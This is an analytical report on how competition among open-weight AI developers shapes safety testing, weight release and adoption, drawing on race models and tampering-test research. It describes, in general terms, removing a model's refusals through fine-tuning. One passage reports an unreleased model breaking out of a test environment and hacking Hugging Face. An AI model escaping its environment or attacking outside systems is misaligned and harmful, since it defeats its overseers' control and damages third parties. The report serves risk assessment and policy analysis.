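# How Competition Among Open-Weight AI Developers Shapes Safety Testing, Disclosure and Release

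## Open-weight releases and the developers who compete through them

A trained large language model is a file containing a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. To train the model, a developer uses a computer to adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

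An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer offers for download. Users can then run it on their own computers, study how it works and modify it, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) explains. "Open" means less here than it does in software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

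Most people use AI through a hosted service instead. They send prompts to a model running on servers operated by the developer or another company, and receive only the answers. Software developers connect to the service through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The operator sees the traffic and can filter it, change the model or close an account. Many models are available both as downloadable weights and through a hosted service, in which case the developer's filters protect only the copy on its own servers.

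### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards. A company can use separate programs to filter a hosted model's prompts and answers. It can publish those programs along with the weights, but a user who runs the model at home can leave them off. Refusals trained into the weights remain after download, but a determined user can remove them by fine-tuning (a further, much shorter round of training), and people have already published thousands of text models altered to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the job laborious.

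The developer can also no longer see who uses the model or for what. It can't check customers' identities, spot patterns of misuse or ban anyone from using the model.

Flaws are harder to fix in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. That August it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had a similar flaw, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone install it or delete the old one.

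The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's evaluation body, also concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that these options disappear permanently on release. This is true for anyone who wants to escape control, but less true of ordinary use, because many people run open models through hosting companies that can still filter requests and close accounts.

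### What everyone else gains

UK AISI also describes the benefits of open models. An organisation can run one privately, with no data going back to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for the computing. No supplier can change the model or retire it. Users can also choose among hosting companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, records Kimi K2.5 running at Fireworks and GLM-4.7 at Together, though neither company developed the model it hosts. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. At list prices, one long simulated cyberattack in UK AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

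Researchers also benefit, because some safety work requires access to the weights. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model on cloud chips it arranged itself.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the main site on which developers publish weights. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Hugging Face defended itself with an open model of Chinese origin, running on its own servers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the guardrails on commercial services blocked the security work. The open model's lack of those guardrails helped Hugging Face, but it would have helped an attacker just as much.

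### The main competitors

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 reasoning model. It published the weights of V4 Pro in spring 2026 and has since released a series of cheaper "Flash" models. Alibaba has the broadest range, with more than 460 open models in its Qwen family, but it withholds the weights of its largest models. Qwen3-Max was available only through an API in September 2025. Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, is also API-only, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The smaller Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, can be downloaded.

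Moonshot publishes the weights of its flagship models. It launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by the end of that month. It released the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Tencent, MiniMax and the phone maker Xiaomi also publish weights. Tencent's latest model is Hy4, and MiniMax released M3.1 Flash on 19 October.

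American developers mostly sell access to their best models and give away weaker ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before its closed model GPT-5. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. That gap is about as wide as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the model OpenAI gave away was roughly a generation behind the one it was selling that week.

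Meta did more than anyone to start open-weight competition, and many Chinese developers first built on its Llama models. In April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through an API, then returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, as the Hindustan Times reported. Google keeps its Gemini models closed but publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Epoch AI classes the weights of Gemma 4, released in April, as open with restricted use, and Google had released no successor by late November. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, including a recent one that transcribes calls on a single processor. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in early November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

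Amazon, a newcomer among US open-weight developers, published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Ergo first among US open-weight models but behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How many people use them

Every adoption figure counts something different, and several come from parties with an interest in the result.

Downloads are the most quoted measure. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, cites Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, which gave Chinese models 41% of the site's downloads, more than American ones. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, gives 3 billion downloads for Qwen over six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, from the same Chinese state newspaper, Global Times, describes Alibaba's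 3 billion as a cumulative total. If so, it is not comparable with six months of Google and Meta downloads. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file many times and a downloaded model may never be run.

Counts of the models that people build on top of others are a closer measure of real work, but they also disagree. Alibaba claims over 300,000 Qwen derivatives, while 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, puts the number at over 170,000. A Korean think tank studied a narrower sample, the 1,845 models that Korea-based accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026). The think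 tank counted published models, not the services mentioned in the headline, and an industry official quoted in the article connects the rise with lightweight experiments and day-to-day development.

The usual source for how much models are used is OpenRouter, a company that passes software developers' requests on to many models. It counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. For the week of 19 to 25 October, Global Times' *DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* gives 93.5 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 22.5 trillion for American ones, out of 188 trillion. The article assigns the remaining 72 trillion or so to neither country. OpenRouter's counts also exclude people who use ChatGPT,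 Claude or Gemini directly, and its rankings change quickly. Use of DeepSeek's top model that week had grown ninefold in seven days, and the model in third place was free. These figures are good evidence of what cost-conscious developers choose, but not of world market share.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, measured model use in scientific papers, a source that no vendor controls. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Qwen appeared in 22.0%, Llama in 8.6% and gpt-oss in 0.7%. Much of Qwen's use comes from China. After statistical adjustment, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 37.1% of choices in papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation and 9.2% in papers with no observed link to China.

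Open models rarely replace closed ones outright. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

### How far they trail the closed models

The capability lag matters to safety because it gives defenders time. An open model without enforceable filters may be capable of the same cyberattacks some months after the best closed model is.

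Most estimates start with an open model's score and measure how much earlier a closed model first reached it. By Raschka's count, for instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out.

| Estimate (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open and best closed models, general index, average since January | 4 months |
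| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, from the release dates of comparable models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| 凤凰网, December, citing Hugging Face | Leading open models, AI World ranking | 2 to 5 months |
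| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that aren't public. It weighted cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. It then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty, treating the chance of success as a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly fourteen times V4 Pro's.

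V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 60%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, likewise finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that outside hosts may run open models badly and so make them look worse. That probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score.

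UK AISI looked only at hacking, and the gap it found between GLM-5.2 and closed models depended on the kind of task. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organizations use different tests, so these numbers aren't good evidence that the gap is widening.

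The measured lag also depends on which model is chosen and on the day of the count. CAISI found different lags for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 within three months, and Epoch AI's four months is an average over several leading models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because no better open model had appeared. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case all these public dates understate the lead.

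An open model can be only a few months behind a comparable closed model and still score well below the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests, while the best closed model scored 60. By late November, the top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the top open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the wider gap comes from a change to the index, which Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt so that developers could not train on most of the test.

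Tom's Hardware also projects that the Chinese lag may grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to rented chips and American companies make it harder to copy from their models. By Raschka's measure, the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind at the start of December.

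## How competition changes the incentive to do safety work

### Why developers publish weights

A company a few months behind the leaders will struggle to sell its model as the best available, but if it publishes the weights, it can still get many people to build on the model. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), says outsiders then do part of the work of building an ecosystem, which helps a firm trying to catch up with an incumbent.

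Open release also lets other companies supply computing capacity that the developer lacks. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once Moonshot published the weights, hosting companies could serve the customers it had turned away. Few of those customers could have run K3 themselves, since Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI processors (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access, but it now competes with the hosts.

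Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that US chip controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power, which makes publishing model weights more attractive to them. He doesn't think the controls fully explain the practice. Meta, Google and Mistral also publish weights, and the controls don't apply to them.

Open weights also put pressure on rivals' prices. If several hosts can run the same model, none of them can charge much more than the others, and closed developers have to compete with all of them. DeepSeek charges as little as $0.15 per million input tokens, against $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026), which also reports that American companies have responded with cheaper models. Token prices can mislead, because one model may need many more tokens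 than another to do the same job. Artificial Analysis compared the cost of a whole workload and found an even wider gap, from $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to $3.15 with Claude Fable 5 (Business Standard, 2026). DeepSeek's low prices are partly due to its own efficiency, so open release isn't the only reason prices are falling.

Lower model prices benefit companies that earn their money from other products. Nvidia sells more chips and Microsoft sells more cloud computing when people run more models of any kind. Both companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the Trump administration not to restrict open models.

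A strong open release can also make a small company famous. DeepSeek's R1 set off a sell-off that cut Nvidia's market value by $593 billion in one day, and Chinese competitors rushed to release upgrades, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI rivals intensify competition as DeepSeek prepares new model launch*. By autumn 2026 Moonshot had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion round, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. Investors had other reasons to back both companies, so these sums don't measure the value of open release alone. Publishing a model also gives a company access to programmers worldwide who improve it without joining the company, according to GZERO Media. Engineers who admire the model may also apply for jobs there, though neither GZERO Media nor Scientific American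 gives evidence of that.

Once one company publishes its model weights, others may feel they have to follow. MiniMax started out closed, then changed its strategy after R1 and released the weights of MiniMax-Text-01, according to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models.

### Who pays for safety work

Safety work takes staff and computing time, and it delays release, which hurts the developer when models become outdated quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Two more months of testing before release would have used up most of the model's time near the top.

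Safeguards can also make a model less useful. When guardrails on commercial services blocked Hugging Face's security work after the July break-in, the company turned to the open GLM-5.2 instead, and the operators of those services lost a customer with a legitimate need.

Most of the benefit of safety work goes to people other than the developer. People it protects from AI-assisted attacks don't pay the developer for that protection. Competing developers avoid the public backlash that a bad incident would bring on the whole industry, and hosts receive a tested model without paying for the tests. Commey models a private developer as maximising π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm its release causes, and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears itself. If χ is one tenth, the developer gains from a test that costs 1 only if the test prevents harm of more than 10.

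A small example with illustrative numbers shows what competition adds. Two developers, A and B, share a market worth 10. If both test their models, or both skip testing, each gets 5. If only one skips, it launches sooner and gets 7, leaving 3 for the other. Testing costs 1. Every untested release costs each developer 2, because the public and the government react against the whole industry.

| | B tests | B skips |
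|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A skips** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests, A gets 5 − 1 = 4 by testing and 7 − 2 = 5 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 by testing and 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 by skipping. A therefore gets 1 more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

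A charge of more than 1 on untested releases changes the result. With a charge of 1.5, skipping earns 3.5 against a developer that tests and −0.5 against one that skips, so testing is better in both cases. The charge could be a fine, a higher insurance premium or the loss of a large contract. The example also leaves out harm to anyone other than the two developers. If an untested model helps a criminal empty someone's bank account, that loss isn't in the table, and a charge just above 1 would be too low to cover it.

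### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

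A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of ε/*n* that the team ruins a race it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

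The teams behave differently when they know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* sets its safety at *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If every capability is public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
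|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. So does a higher μ, because precautions then have less effect on who wins. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when μ is high and teams know only their own capabilities. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

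The public case is the closest to today's market, in which anyone can download and measure a competitor's open model. Under the formula, a leader whose advantage shrinks by half takes half the precautions. In other respects, the race model fits open-weight releases badly. It assumes a single race with one winner, and only the winner's safety matters. Open-weight AI models stay available after release, so a criminal can choose whichever is easiest to misuse. The race model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team, which gives each a selfish reason for caution. A developer lacks that reason when its AI model mostly harms strangers.

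### When withholding a model helps

Commey starts after the race, when a developer already has a dangerous model, and asks whom the developer would slow down by keeping the weights private. He compares four policies by their effect on society as a whole: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards.

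Three groups want the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal it, distil it or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunists use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many people who maintain software and protect networks, often with little money. The main quantities, with the values Commey assumes for his baseline, are:

| Quantity | Baseline |
|---|---|
| λ_S, the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute | 0.95 a year (average wait 1.05 years) |
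| λ_D, the same rate for defenders | 0.70 a year (average wait 1.43 years) |
| ρ, the rate at which later costs and benefits count for less | 0.35 a year |
| Rate at which selected defenders put protection in place | 2.5 a year |
| Usefulness of the model to adversaries; to defenders | 1.10; 0.95 |
| Yearly cost of misuse by opportunists, without safeguards | 0.62 |
| Share of that misuse that safeguards deter | 62% |
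| Defensive value lost because safeguards get in the way | 13% |
| One-off cost of being unable to recall the weights, with safeguards; without | 0.38; 0.52 |

When adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D), withholding a model gives adversaries more time with the capability. At the baseline, after discounting, adversaries have it for the equivalent of 2.09 years and defenders for 1.90. Release most helps people who would otherwise still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, after one year release has added 0.50 units of expected capability to defenders and 0.39 to adversaries. In another of Commey's cases, where defenders find substitutes quickly (1.5 a year) and adversaries slowly (0.2 a year), release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. In both cases opportunists gain almost the full benefit of the model, because they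 would rarely find a substitute.

In the simplest version of the model, hosted access is better overall than release if λ_S, the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, is below ρθ/(1 − θ). Here θ is the advantage hosted access would have over release if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is one half and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so hosted access is better if adversaries would take more than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunists do great damage or permanent release has large downsides, hosted access is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. If θ is 0 or less, release is better even if adversaries could never find a substitute.

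Early access helps defenders only if they finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the baseline case, a one-year window gives them a 70% chance of doing so. With slow defenders (a rate of 0.5 a year) and fast adversaries (4 a year), the chance is 11%, which is about the most that a window of any length could give them. Kimi K3's weights were released 11 days after its hosted launch. A window that short would give defenders about a 7% chance in the baseline case, and Moonshot had opened the hosted model to ordinary subscribers, not to selected defenders.

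Commey ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access only in 18.3%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. Hosted access was best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. The direction of the results is more informative than the percentages. Hosted access was best in only 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest.

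A company decides whether to release a model's weights based on its own interests, which may differ from society's. Commey points out that a closed developer earns subscription revenue by withholding weights even if this protects nobody, so it may withhold too much. An open developer may publish too much, because it gains users and damages a competitor's business while other people bear the harm from misuse. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute makes a similar point about closed American companies. He believes many of their safety concerns are sincere, but notes that cheap competitors also threaten their profits.

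Competition also makes one company's restraint less valuable. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In Commey's terms, each such release gives adversaries and defenders another substitute, so withholding the next developer's weights delays fewer people.

### How well the models fit real markets

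If enough buyers cared about safety, both developers in the two-developer example would test without any fine. Skipping tests is profitable there only because it wins an extra 2 in sales, so safety-conscious customers would need to reduce that gain to less than 1. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this effect by giving unsafe developers some chance of exposure, after which nobody buys their product. In the two-developer example, a developer that stood to lose its whole market share would gain nothing by being the only one to skip testing once the chance of exposure exceeded one in seven.

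Evidence that buyers favor safer models is limited. Chinese models took about 48% of requests on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. The Dong-A Ilbo attributes the Chinese models' appeal to strong performance at a low price. Fortune (2026) reports that American start-ups and some of the largest US companies are quietly adopting them. These customers may still care about safety, since usage figures don't show why they chose a model. Some buyers do reject Chinese models, including the US Commerce Department and the Navy, which have blocked DeepSeek on government devices, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). But such bans give other Chinese companies little reason to do more safety testing if they expect to be blocked whatever the results.

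Hosts could demand test results before offering a model. A large host that serves banks or hospitals has good reason to do this because its customers would blame it if the model failed. But it would lose some business, since any other host can download the same model and offer it without requiring test results.

Developers also compete again with every new release, which gives them a reason to test. Suppose that each developer in the example tests as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other skips. Skipping then gains a developer 1 now and loses it 3 in every later round, so testing is the better choice if it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. This works only if each developer can see whether the other tested, and cooperation becomes harder to sustain as more companies enter. Skipping can also persist, because a developer that expects the other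 to skip every time gains nothing by testing alone.

A more elaborate model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has the same ambiguity. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing becomes more likely when safety research advances faster, when the danger is greater, and when firms care more about the future. But a race is still possible even when safety research keeps up almost exactly with capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to governments and rejects the usual view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that winning may be worth less than people assume.

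*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a repeated race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

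After their original predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. The link between falling behind and choosing the unsafe option was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the researchers included. Another experiment needs to confirm both patterns, because the researchers didn't predict them. The players also bore the risk themselves, while an AI developer can pass much of its risk on to others.

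Delay may hurt an open-weight developer less than it does in these models, because the developer can sell hosted access while it finishes testing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work in August, and its OpenRouter requests still more than doubled in one week of October. This is only one week at one company, but it suggests that a developer can delay publishing weights without losing its place in the market.

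### Release pace and shortened testing

Developers release models very quickly. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Gemma 4, Qwen3.6-27B and V4, respectively, within about three weeks in April 2026. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 new models, including image and voice models, from ten leading Chinese companies in September, according to 聯合新聞網's *不聽美企喊放慢？*, a Taiwanese news report. NDTV counted 10 to 12 from the major American developers that month, but it included updates and variants, so the two counts don't show which country's developers release models faster.

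The Taiwanese report also cites BenchLM, a site that tracks models. BenchLM recorded 2 language models from eight leading Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. The first figure looks too low for eight active companies, and the increase from the second quarter to the third is small. BenchLM recorded 59 American models over the same nine months, about 50% more than the Chinese total of 39.

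Competition is an obvious explanation for this pace, but a shift to smaller models could also explain it. Nikkei reports that Chinese companies are concentrating on small, cheap models because AI agents use so many tokens. Smaller models take less computing to train, so a company can release more of them without changing its testing. The companies also disagree about whether haste is a problem. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, a DeepSeek engineer rejected the idea, saying that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

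The best-known evidence of shortened testing concerns closed models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources also described less thorough work with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that GPT-4 had received six months of testing in 2023, while some later models received less than a week. One current tester called the change reckless.

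These accounts all draw on a single newspaper report, and they differ on which competitors were pressuring OpenAI. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasises open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. OpenAI could also have shortened its tests because it had automated some of them, or because each new model differed less from the last. To show that open-weight competition was the cause, researchers would need testing times for several companies before and after a rival's release, including some companies that the release didn't threaten.

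Developers also became more cautious while competition was increasing. In April 2026, the same month as the three open releases, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to approved security partners, and OpenAI soon did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

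## Testing and protecting a model before its weights are published

### What a test of the shipped model misses

Google and Meta have estimated the danger of some open-weight releases by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this covers only the version the developer ships, which an attacker can change. OpenAI ran the study before it released gpt-oss-120b. One of the study's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model as released scored about 0% because it refused every question. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%.

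Dombrowski and Cundy (2025) combine ability and refusal in one figure by multiplying a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biological knowledge by the share of harmful requests it complies with. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of requests, while a second answers 20% correctly and complies with 20%. Both score 4%. If an attacker then trains both to comply with everything, the first scores 80% and the second 20%. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, call the difference between a model with and without its safeguards the safety gap. Here it is 76 points for the first model and 16 for the second. A developer that tested only the released versions would have rated the two as equally dangerous. The multiplication is rough, since a model may refuse exactly the questions it could answer best.

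Refusals also hinder honest testers. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the safety non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish testing its hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The open GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in hacking or dual-use biology (research that can serve medicine or weapons). An attacker would have few refusals to remove from GLM-5.2, so a tampering test would mainly show how much ability further training could add.

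Besides fine-tuning downloaded models, people merge them, compress them or delete parts of them, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which each of these changes made a model less safe. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can also weaken the safeguards without noticing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to consider the full range of altered versions that users might produce. It treats ordinary testing, in which the tester only sends prompts and reads answers, as a lower bound on the worst case.

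### Choosing an attacker

A tampering test starts by specifying a harm and an attacker. Different attackers require different tests, because a novice with a laptop may do no more than download a version whose refusals someone else has already removed, while a well-funded laboratory could train the model for months.

Developers' safety frameworks are often vague about who might attack using their models. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the frameworks of twelve developers. Magic, an AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Other companies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms. Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI described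 no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their models' weights, have largely stayed out of this public discussion, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

Zhang proposes that evaluators describe an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in an existing service | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
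| Knowledge of biology, hacking or another harmful field | None that is relevant | Mastery and original work |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Equipment and access | Whatever the public can get | Large facilities, sustained over time |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

The attributes can vary separately. A small cell of extremists may have little money and no laboratory, but plenty of expertise and months to spare. The attacker's profile also affects how a tester should score the model. If the attacker can keep trying after repeated failures, a tester can reasonably count a task as solved when the model succeeds once in 100 attempts. For an attacker with little time or money, five attempts may be more realistic. Two companies that make these choices differently can publish similar-looking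 results about different risks. Zhang's tiers would let readers see where the companies disagree, though they wouldn't settle which attacker to worry about.

OpenAI and Meta disagreed about how capable an attacker to assume. When Meta tested Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, so it didn't test malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of more than $1 million. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. That corresponds to the fourth of Zhang's five tiers for both technical skill and money. OpenAI didn't specify how many people the attacker has or how long they can work.

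### How OpenAI altered and tested gpt-oss

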